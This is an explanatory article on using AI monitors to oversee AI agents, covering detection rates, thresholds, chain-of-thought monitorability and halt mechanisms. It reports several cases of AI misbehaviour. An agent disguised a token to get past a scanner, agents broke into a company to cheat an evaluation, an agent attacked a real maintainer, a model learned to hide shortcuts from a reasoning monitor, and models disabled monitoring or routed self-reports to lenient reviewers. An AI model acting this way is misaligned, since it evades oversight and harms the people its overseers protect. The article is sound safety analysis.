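# Using one AI model to supervise another, and whether a model without goals can do the job

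## What an AI monitor is and what it is asked to do

An AI monitor is an AI model that examines the behaviour of another AI model and gives a verdict on it. Companies use monitors mostly with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and visiting websites. The verdict may be a label, such as "violation", or an estimated probability that an action will do harm. The software around the two models may then block the action, pause the agent or alert a person.

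AI monitoring involves three parties. The watched model does the work, the monitor examines that work, and the director sets the monitor's rules and decides how to act on its verdicts. The director is always a person or an organisation, and more than one can share the role, as when a developer ships a monitor with default rules and a customer changes them.

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, discusses monitoring alongside two other forms of oversight: audits of a model before its release and investigations after an incident. Monitoring takes place while the model is working, when somebody could still prevent the harm. Preventing it depends on several steps, and monitors can fail at each of them.

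### A coding agent and five rules

Suppose that a firm lets a coding agent work on its servers. An employee gives the agent a task, such as making the nightly sales report run faster, and the agent proposes one command after another. Before any command runs, a monitor checks it against the firm's policy, which has five written rules:

1. The agent must not delete or overwrite data that the firm cannot restore.
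2. The agent must not send the firm's code, data or passwords to any destination outside the firm.
3. The agent must not use a password or access key that the employee did not give it for the task.
4. The agent must not switch off or alter the logs, the backups, the monitor or its own permissions.
5. The agent must not install software from outside the firm, except packages that the project's list of required software already names.

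The firm is the director here, and its rules are a shortened version of a policy in real use. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor that Anthropic built for its coding agent, Claude Code. The default policy has more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, leaking it, weakening security and skipping review on shared systems. It also has exceptions, including one for packages that a project already declares. Much of the monitor's instructions is fixed, but customers can specify which systems count as trusted, what to block and what to exempt.

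Suppose the agent proposes to install a package. The software holds the command and sends it to the monitor with the employee's request. Rule 5 matches, so the monitor checks the exception. If the package is on the project's list, the verdict is "no violation" and the command runs. Otherwise the verdict is "violation", and the software blocks the command and returns the reason to the agent, which can look for another way to do the task.

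Claude Code's monitor works in much the same order (rules, then exceptions, then what the user asked for), and the last step is the hardest to specify. A user who types "clean up old branches" has not clearly authorised the agent to delete copies of the code that colleagues share. Anthropic therefore instructs the monitor to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to a human.

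### What the monitor receives

A monitor's input can include the watched model's actions, its written reasoning and its internal activity. Actions are the model's commands, edits and web requests. Written reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is the text the model writes while working towards an answer. Internal activity is the numbers the model's network computes as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). Engineers can train a small detector, called a probe, to pick out patterns in those numbers. The interpretability company Goodfire trained one to detect reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire reported in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour.

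A monitor sometimes works better with less input. Anthropic gives its Claude Code monitor only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive excuse might change the verdict, and the text of files and web pages, because outsiders can plant instructions there. When Anthropic put this material back in, the monitor did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. But the restriction also removes useful evidence. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

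OpenAI chose differently for Auto-review, the equivalent check in its coding agent Codex. The reviewing model receives the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a heavier system that OpenAI runs for its own research, which uses all three kinds of input. Probes run on every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more compute-intensive automated investigators. These examine the commands, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central switch for its research computers, then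 halts the model's output within 35 seconds of the decision. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. Unlike the monitor in Claude Code, which holds back each command until it has a verdict, this system raises an alarm about activity already under way.

### Where the proposal comes from

An early statement of the idea is Tallinn and Ngo's book chapter *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*. They use "delegate" to mean an AI that makes decisions for a person on request and has no lasting goals beyond the task. They argue that people will have to keep evaluating such systems after release, and will eventually be unable to do it alone, because AI systems decide faster and generate more data than humans can follow. More skilled systems are also harder to evaluate. Experts in chess and Go already struggle to tell a machine's blunder from a brilliant move.

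In their chapter, Tallinn and Ngo described two ways for AI to help supervise other AI. People could use it as a tool, for example a model that imitates human ratings so that a small number of them can cover a long training run. Or they could delegate the supervision to another AI, which a further AI might supervise in turn. They called this "recursive supervision" and described it as speculative at the time.

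The quantity of material has since become a practical problem. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, then had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the team used AI to read the transcripts and spent roughly $400,000 on it.

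People also fail to check carefully when the material comes in small pieces. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

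Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had none of their own code at stake, so a careful engineer working on a live system might do much better. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But the decline over a session is what you would expect from fatigue, and the gap is wide. In August 2026 Anthropic made the monitor the default for individual subscribers and teams.

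*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason why OpenAI uses a separate model. It argues that an agent trained to finish tasks is under pressure to treat a request for approval as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox, a walled-off area where the agent may act freely. The reviewer, called Auto-review, examined the other 720 and refused seven.

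### How language models come to behave as they do

Later arguments about goals depend on how developers train language models, usually in two stages. In the first stage, prediction, the developer feeds a network enormous amounts of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. The training procedure adjusts billions of numbers in the network to lower the average penalty. The resulting model continues a text roughly as people would have, whether the text is a proof, a polite reply or a threat.

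The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model produces answers or carries out tasks, and a person, an automatic test or another model scores the results. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, even if it isn't what the developer intended. Tallinn and Ngo describe an experiment in which a person rewarded a simulated robot claw for grasping a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, so that the claw only appeared to grasp the ball. Language models face similar pressures. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer in *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out faults in their own work, because doing so lowers their reward.

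Even a perfectly chosen reward leaves a doubt about what the model has learned. Tallinn and Ngo imagine an agent that earns reward by following instructions in a world full of traps. It learns to avoid the traps. One possible agent avoids them only in order to carry out its instructions, and another avoids them because it has come to pursue survival for its own sake. Both earn nearly the same reward, so training cannot be relied on to produce the former. They may part ways only later, for instance when someone instructs the agent to walk into a trap. (What it takes for a model to have a goal at all is a separate question.)

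Today's monitors usually go through the same two stages. At launch, the monitor in Claude Code ran on Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose Anthropic model, and Auto-review ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. A set of instructions turned each model into a monitor.

### Three kinds of misbehaviour

In an honest error, the watched model acts on a mistaken belief. For example, the firm's agent deletes a table of customer records that it mistook for a temporary copy. In a related case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

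In a knowing breach, the model is aware of a restriction and gets round it anyway, usually to finish the task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a clear example. A scanner had blocked one of the model's commands because it contained an access token, a string that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them only when the program ran. It said in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

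A model goes further when it pursues an aim that nobody assigned and shapes its visible behaviour so that overseers do not notice. The firm's agent might speed up the sales report as asked while copying access keys for later use. When Anthropic introduced its monitor, it wrote that it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice, though it tests each new model for this. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against such a model, which could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

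Real cases do not always fit under one heading. An agent that meets a login error and looks for other access keys is overeager. That is a knowing breach only if it recognised the limit, and otherwise an error. Outsiders can also cause misbehaviour through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. A monitor that judges only actions can block all of this misbehaviour without knowing the cause. The cause matters more when the action looks innocent, because the monitor must then find evidence in the agent's reasoning or internal activity, and an agent that conceals its aim will leave less evidence in its reasoning.

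### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Monitors make two kinds of errors. The miss rate is the share of real violations that the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the level of suspicion above which an intervention follows. Lowering the threshold makes the same monitor miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms.

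Anthropic's system first checks each command with a fast filter that is instructed to block when in doubt. A slower stage, which reasons before it answers, then re-examines whatever the filter flagged.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real commands | Misses on 52 real overreaching commands | Misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

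The slower stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more violations through. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Miss rates also depend on the test. In the experiment with paid testers, where the commands were plainly dangerous, the monitor missed 11%.

Because violations are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose the firm's agent issues 10,000 commands and ten of them break a rule. With both stages, the monitor catches about eight of the ten and wrongly stops about forty harmless commands, so roughly one alarm in six is real. The fast filter alone catches about nine but also raises about 850 false alarms.

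The threshold for stopping a command should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that a command is a violation, *M* the harm from letting a violation through and *F* the harm from stopping a harmless command. Letting the command run does *pM* of harm on average, and stopping it does (1 − *p*)*F*. Stopping does less harm on average whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed violation harms the firm 99 times as much as a false alarm, the monitor should stop any command with more than a 1% chance of being a violation.

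Directors can change the consequences of these errors as well as the threshold. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, because the system tells the agent why it refused a command and the agent tries something else. This makes a cautious setting easier to tolerate. OpenAI chose a less cautious setting for the model that reviews every code change inside the company, accepting somewhat more missed faults in return for fewer false alarms. It reasoned that engineers bypass a check that raises too many.

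## From noticing misbehaviour to stopping it

For a monitor to prevent harm, four things have to happen. Evidence of the misbehaviour must reach the monitor (visibility), and the monitor must identify the misbehaviour (recognition). A person or software must then act on the monitor's verdict (action) before the harm occurs (timing).

Suppose the firm's coding agent sends an access key to an outside server, which breaks rule 2. If the monitor receives only the name of the program that the agent ran, visibility fails. If the monitor reads the full command but mistakes the server for one of the firm's own, recognition fails. If the monitor's verdict goes to a mailbox that nobody checks, action fails. If an engineer reads the verdict an hour after the key has left, timing fails.

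### How the four steps combine

The probability of stopping a violation is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(stopped) = P(visible) × P(recognised, if visible) × P(acted on, if recognised) × P(in time, if acted on)

Suppose the four values are 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90, which are invented but chosen to look good. Their product is about 0.73, so more than a quarter of violations get through even though no step fails more than one time in ten. Perfect recognition would raise the product only to 0.81. Published miss rates can therefore mislead, because many tests give the monitor the evidence and stop at its verdict, which measures only recognition.

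A watched model may also try to misbehave more than once. If ten attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.73 to the tenth power, or about 4%. For a 90% chance of stopping all ten, the system would have to stop each one about 99% of the time, so each step would have to work about 99.7% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. At the other extreme, all ten attempts exploit the same weakness, so the system has a 73% chance of stopping all of them and a 27% chance of stopping none. Repeated attempts by one model against one monitor probably fall between these extremes.

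The outcome also depends on what the director does after catching the first attempt. If the software blocks it and lets the agent carry on, ten independent attempts produce 2.7 successes on average. If the director shuts the agent down at the first catch, the agent gets something through only if its first attempt succeeds, which has a 27% chance. But this policy would also shut down well-behaved agents after a false alarm. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an agent that issues 100 harmless commands has a 63% chance of setting off at least one. Claude Code's limits of three blocks in a row or twenty in a session are a compromise between the two policies.

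### Rare harms and many alarms

False alarms also affect the people who handle them. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and ten of those actions are harmful. A monitor with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags nine of the ten. It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless actions, so only about one alarm in 112 is real.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

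P(harmful, if flagged) = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

When *b* is tiny, the false alarm rate affects this result far more than the miss rate does. Reducing the miss rate from 10% to zero would add one real alarm a day, while reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 900 false ones.

The table uses invented but plausible numbers to show what happens when the director moves the threshold, assuming a person needs five minutes to check an alarm.

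| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Hours of checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2% | 5% | 9.8 | 5,000 | 417 |
| Low | 10% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 84 |
| High | 30% | 0.1% | 7 | 100 | 9 |
| Very high | 50% | 0.01% | 5 | 10 | 1.3 |

If the company employs three reviewers for eight hours each, they can check 288 alarms a day. At the low threshold they get through about 29% of the alarms, and if they take them in random order they find between two and three of the ten harmful actions. At the high threshold they check everything and find seven. The monitor with the worse miss rate thus leads to more catches, because the reviewers can keep up with it. (Sorting the alarms by suspicion would help at the low threshold, but in effect it raises the threshold again.)

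The company could instead let software block every flagged action. This would remove the need for reviewers but wrongly block about 1,000 actions a day, which may be tolerable if the agent can try another way. The company could also pass the alarms to a second monitor. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about eight real alarms and ten false ones would remain. Whether two models' mistakes are independent is a difficult question.

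### What the monitor can see

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* studied weak monitors that watch stronger agents. Giving the monitor more computing time improved its performance, and the improvement was greater when it could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's answers also helped.

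The paper also describes a way to make monitoring easier. A developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length and performs equally well, though the smaller model uses more computing power overall.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without thinking in text, and on others it tends to write its thoughts down even though it doesn't need to. If a model cannot plan a serious attack without writing out the plan, a monitor that reads the text has something to find. The tendency to write thoughts down is a less reliable basis for monitoring, but it can still expose misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed.

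Both reasons have weakened, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The abstract of the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

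AISI tested necessity with mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing down any working. It rated each problem's difficulty by estimating how many minutes a strong competition-level student would need, not how long the model ran. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got past about six, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings.

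Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a similar measure. It tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions without letting them reason in text before answering. The questions covered mathematics, coding, general knowledge and tool use, and some concerned scheming. Redwood suggests that companies track the result as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do without a monitor seeing it.

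A high score of this kind shows an ability that a model may never use to hide anything. Mathematics is also an odd proxy for misconduct, because forty minutes of competition algebra is one compact chain of steps, whereas breaking into a network usually means trying something, reading the result and trying again. These attempts leave a trail of actions even if the model writes no reasoning, but the monitor then has only the actions to judge by.

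OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how different parts of development affect what a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models with lower perplexity after the prediction stage reasoned better without text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log *p* penalty, which the prediction stage is designed to lower. A model with a perplexity of eight is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some changes to the network's design also improved reasoning without text. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can catch a model, but expects models to become harder to monitor through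 their reasoning as they improve.

AISI also measured that control by explicitly telling models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the report has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. AISI also found that in weakly protected simulated environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

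Developers can accidentally make misbehaviour harder to see. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone counting only those. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Because the penalty applied to the text, the model could avoid it either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

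Even reasoning that nobody has tampered with may be incomplete. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). A monitor can therefore treat a written plan to break a rule as strong evidence of misbehaviour, but should treat innocent-looking reasoning as only weak evidence of good behaviour.

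A developer can find out where the evidence of misbehaviour lies by testing several monitors that receive different information about the same behaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on GPT-6 Astra, describes OpenAI's version of this test. One monitor receives the model's inputs and written reasoning, another receives the inputs, actions and outputs, and a third receives the full context. OpenAI compares the share of misbehaviour that each one catches, both in ordinary conditions and when the model has been given an incentive to avoid detection. If the monitor that relies on reasoning begins to miss more while the one that relies on actions does not, the developer knows that the written reasoning has become worse evidence.

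AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Whether the monitor recognises what it sees

Visible evidence is of little use to a monitor that misjudges it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, measured recognition with 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same kind of task. That makes 3,010 test cases in three categories:

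- Safety and permission violations include harmful advice and insecure program code (1,172 cases).
- Sycophancy and bias cover answers that a hint or social pressure has distorted (962 cases).
- Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in a task or its scoring without doing what the task was for (876 cases).

When labelling sycophancy, the researchers kept an example only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it. This separates the effect of the hint from ordinary mistakes. For specification gaming, two experts had to agree that the model had pursued apparent success while violating the intent of the task.

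They then asked 22 models to judge the cases. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Part of this is because some models have a lower threshold for flagging things. But the correlation is far enough from perfect that the models could also differ considerably in skill, and many had both a higher miss rate and a higher false-alarm rate than some other model.

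The monitors' accuracy depended heavily on the kind of misbehaviour. They detected safety and permission violations most easily. When required to quote evidence for a positive verdict, they missed fewer of these violations but raised many more false alarms, perhaps because a monitor looking for a suspicious line can usually find one. They missed many cases of sycophancy but seldom raised false alarms about it, and requiring quotations helped little. The influence of a hint may be spread across a whole chain of reasoning, with no single sentence to quote.

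Yang and colleagues also tried to train a better monitor, using a small model called Qwen3-4B and examples from a collection of 153,581. Training on insecure code cut the miss rate on insecure code from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in coding tasks. Training on sycophantic answers produced low miss rates almost everywhere, but only because the monitor flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses. Even training on the full collection made the monitor worse at detecting specification gaming in tasks it had not seen, raising the miss rate to 70% from 49% before this training.

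These figures come mostly from inexpensive models (under $10 per million output tokens), so the best current monitors would probably do better. Half of the test cases contain misbehaviour, but in real use the share may be one in ten thousand, so a false alarm rate that looks modest on the benchmark could make a monitor unusable in practice. The training result deserves more weight than the ranking of the models. A director who trains a monitor on known incidents and tests it on similar ones may greatly overestimate how well it works.

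Commercial detectors have shown a similar weakness. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, found that general-purpose models asked to classify requests as harmful or benign did better than specialised products built to spot harmful ones. Some of the specialised products had learned to recognise what attacks tend to look like, but could do little to distinguish requests by their content. They caught none of the plainly worded requests in certain dangerous categories, yet flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it came in the format of a known attack.

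Agents that work for hours are also hard to supervise because each action may look acceptable even when the sequence does not. Reading one employee's file is routine, but reading every file in the personnel system is probably not. When OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model for long-running tasks, it saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring that covers the whole task.

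### Asking the watched model to report itself

The watched model has an advantage over any monitor because it may already have information showing that it is breaking a rule. A developer could therefore give it a way to report itself while it works. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether models would use such a method.

Four models worked on problems that tempted them to misbehave, such as a science question with a hint or a supposedly leaked answer. In other cases, the model had to give personal advice while it could see a detail such as the user's age, to test whether it tailored the advice to that detail. Each model could open a channel to an AI or human monitor, but had to name the misbehaviour, rate its severity, quote the relevant passage and explain its choice of channel. A separate model, GPT-5, read each session and decided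 whether a report was warranted.

When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it. When they were required to use the tools at least once, the figure rose to about 87%. When they were told that using the tools would earn them a better evaluation, it reached 147%, meaning that reports outnumbered the cases that warranted them, and the extra reports concerned trivial matters. No model reported severe misbehaviour under any of these conditions.

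Under the required and rewarded conditions, most models preferred the AI monitor to the human one. Their outputs described it as more efficient or less of a burden, although the tool descriptions mentioned neither. Golchin and Wetter then offered an AI monitor and three human ones, described as junior, senior and lead. The AI and the junior reviewer received most of the reports, the senior far fewer and the lead almost none. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models choose the monitor they perceive as most lenient.

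A more innocent explanation is that in many workplaces minor problems properly go to a junior colleague first, and a model trained on human text may have picked up that custom. The severity ratings are partial evidence against this. In one case that GPT-5 rated as severe, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported itself but called the problem minor, and gave that as its reason for not involving a human. But GPT-5's ratings could also be wrong, and each type of misbehaviour had only 50 test problems.

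Some models also switched monitoring off. In a variant where the first calls to the chosen channel failed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro disabled monitoring in 47% of its runs with two channels, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at most 3%. These differences suggest that willingness to report depends on training. Golchin and Wetter cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which agents trained to report their own scheming left less of it undetected than comparable external monitors did. A self-report is useful evidence, but the director can infer very little from the lack of one. A director who wants reports from the watched model should not let it choose who receives them.

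### A correct verdict that changes nothing

A model can correctly classify a request as harmful and still answer it. In the CeSIA tests, researchers asked each model whether a request was harmful and, separately, gave it the request directly. The models often answered requests they had classified as harmful. Behaviour did not match classification on roughly 30% of requests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on more than half for Grok-2 and Mistral Large.

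Those percentages also include cases where a model refused a request it had judged benign, so the share of harmful requests answered must be lower. CeSIA ran its tests in early 2025, and current models may be more consistent. Even so, the tests show that a model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones will not necessarily act on that judgement.

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. The institute had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, in a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real people and systems outside their task. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.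 AISI says no harm resulted.

AISI replayed the scenario for an analysis it published in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. The model could make the right judgement, but that judgement did not restrain it while it was pursuing a task, so the attacks did not come simply from ignorance.

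This is a reason not to rely on the watched model's own sense of right and wrong, however well it answers questions about ethics. It also supports the case for a separate judge, because the same model often gave the verdict a monitor should give when it had only to answer a question, with no task to finish. If software had enforced that verdict, it would not have mattered whether the model was disposed to obey it.

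This support is limited, because a monitor that is "often" right may still miss a large share of cases. The researchers also asked the model about the issue directly, whereas a monitor would have to find it among thousands of ordinary commands. And a monitor that judges well in an interview might be unwilling to raise an alarm against another model, so its willingness to do so needs separate evidence.

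A supervisor's verdict can also fail to lead to action for more ordinary reasons. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that one of the events that led OpenAI to revise its procedures was an alert that did not bring about the expected stop. In a system that depends on people, somebody has to be on duty, understand the alert, have the authority to stop the job and be willing to use it.

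### How quickly a system can stop

A stop comes in time only if the delays add up to less than the time the harm takes:

time to detect + time to decide + time to halt < time until harm

At OpenAI, Control Room handles the halt, with its limit of 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists it among the company's safeguards from training to release. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how this works:

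1. A monitor examines the reasoning and actions of the watched model. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. An agent needs fresh output from the model for every new step. The next time the job asks for some, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
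4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions and does not check with Control Room every time. OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. This protects against an agent that disables Control Room, but an ordinary fault would also halt research.

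The 35 seconds needed for a halt is short compared with the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff have to check a serious alarm. An agent that issues a command every five seconds could issue seven more during the halt, but about 360 while staff are deciding. A faster switch would therefore hardly change the total, whereas an automatic decision would greatly reduce it. OpenAI has automated this decision for one kind of event. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access, and software automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026).

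Automatic stops suit such events because the test is simple and false alarms should be rare. For a job that shouldn't use the internet, the test is whether it is connected. It is much harder to judge whether a command exceeds what a user had in mind, and an automatic stop based on that judgement would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

A halt also does not undo what the agent has already done. It cannot retrieve a password that the agent has sent out, and cutting off the model's output does not by itself end a program that the agent started on another machine. Checking each command before it runs, as Claude Code's monitor does, solves this timing problem for any violation that the monitor recognises in a single command, but each check adds a short wait. After its incident, AISI began monitoring its tests while they run and tightened control of internet access, which works even if the monitor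 detects nothing. OpenAI also combines monitoring with containment. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models, and OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### When an imperfect monitor still helps

Defenders of monitoring can fairly reply that an imperfect safeguard is still useful. If each violation does limited, repairable damage, such as deleting a file that the firm can restore from a backup, a system that stops 73% of violations reduces expected harm by roughly 73%, which may be well worth the cost of running it.

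The reply is weaker when one success is enough to cause a disaster. To a director who must prevent every one of ten attempts, the 4% chance of stopping them all matters more than the seven or so that fail. Monitoring then has to be combined with measures that limit the damage any single success can do, such as keeping dangerous access keys out of the agent's reach.

A harmful plan is also less likely to succeed if the system has several chances to stop it. If the plan needs two separate actions, and the system has an independent 73% chance of stopping each, the plan succeeds only about 7% of the time. AISI's remark about long and conspicuous misbehaviour is important because a plan with many steps gives the monitor many chances to catch it, provided the monitor does not overlook every step for the same reason.

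Directors who trust their firm's monitor can also cancel out its benefit by giving agents more work, wider access and less human attention. If the monitor lets through 27% of violations, its benefit disappears once attempted violations rise to about 3.7 times their previous number.

Monitoring may also deter misbehaviour, since a model that expects to be caught may not try. Let *s* be the probability of catching and stopping an attempt, *G* what the model would gain by succeeding and *L* what it would lose if caught. The attempt is not worthwhile when *sL* > (1 − *s*)*G*. With *s* at 0.73, the loss has to exceed about 37% of the gain. For deterrence to work, the model must know about the monitor, weigh the consequences of its actions and stand to lose something. Deterrence does not prevent honest errors, because the model does not know that it is doing anything wrong. An agent that breaks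 a rule to finish its task loses almost nothing if the only consequence of being blocked is having to try again.

The evidence on whether models respond in this way is indirect and mixed. In AISI's replays of its July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and said more often that they were being tested. The suspicion of being watched may have restrained them, or better training may have. In 96% of runs in another pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. If suspicion does improve behaviour, visible monitoring might also improve it in everyday use.

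But a model can also respond to a monitor by revealing less to it. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored, and in Google's training run a model learned not to mention shortcuts that it still took. A director who hopes to deter misbehaviour should therefore base the consequences on the model's actions, and should use evidence other than its written reasoning to check whether the misbehaviour has become rarer.

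## Whether two models fail on the same cases

A second model can correct only the mistakes it does not make itself. Suppose the firm's coding agent tries to delete a table of customer records because the table's name ends in "temp". A monitor that also relies on the name will approve the deletion. Its approval may do harm, because the employee will then believe two systems have checked the command.

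The same problem arises when a director adds a second monitor to back up the first. In both cases the director needs to know how often the two models fail on the same case, and can't work that out from their separate error rates.

### How correlation weakens a second check

Two monitors' misses are independent if each monitor is equally likely to miss a violation whether or not the other misses it. The chance that both miss a violation is then the product of their miss rates, so two monitors that each miss 10% of violations would both miss only 1% of them.

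When the misses are not independent, the product needs a correction. Let *a* and *b* be the two miss rates and *r* the correlation between the misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the monitors miss exactly the same violations. Then

P(both miss) = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

This follows from the definition of correlation. Score each monitor 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The average of the two scores multiplied together is the probability that both miss. It exceeds *ab* by the covariance, which equals *r* times the two standard deviations, √(*a*(1 − *a*)) and √(*b*(1 − *b*)). With *a* = *b* = 0.1, the formula gives:

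| Correlation *r* | Violations that both miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

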